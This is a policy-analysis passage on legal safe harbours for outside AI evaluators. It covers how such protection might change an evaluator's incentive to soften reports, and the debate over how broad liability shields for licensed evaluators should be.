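A safe harbour is a promise, in law or in a company's terms, that researchers who follow certain rules will not be sued or lose their accounts. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop where the demands included legal protection for outside evaluators. A safe harbour costs little compared with a grant programme, and it would help most with tests of jailbreaks and serious misuse. It could therefore widen the range of topics evaluators choose and reduce the pressure to soften their reports.

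In the earlier example of an evaluator deciding whether to soften a report, a harsh report cost it an expected $500,000 in lost access. If a rule against retaliation cut the added risk of losing access from 10 percentage points to 2, that expected loss would fall to $100,000. Softening the report would cost more, an expected $200,000 in damage to the evaluator's reputation even with only a 1% chance of discovery, so honesty would now be the better choice. The rule would have to cover a developer's refusal to grant access to its next model, but it is hard to prove that a refusal is retaliation if access is voluntary.

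The main disagreement is over how much legal protection evaluators should get. Brundage and colleagues want to protect only people who follow established good practice, so that victims of careless testing still have a remedy. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, would go further and shield licensed evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That might encourage more organisations to take on risky tests, but it would also protect an evaluator that negligently approved a dangerous model. An unlicensed university team testing a subject that no official programme covers might get no protection.
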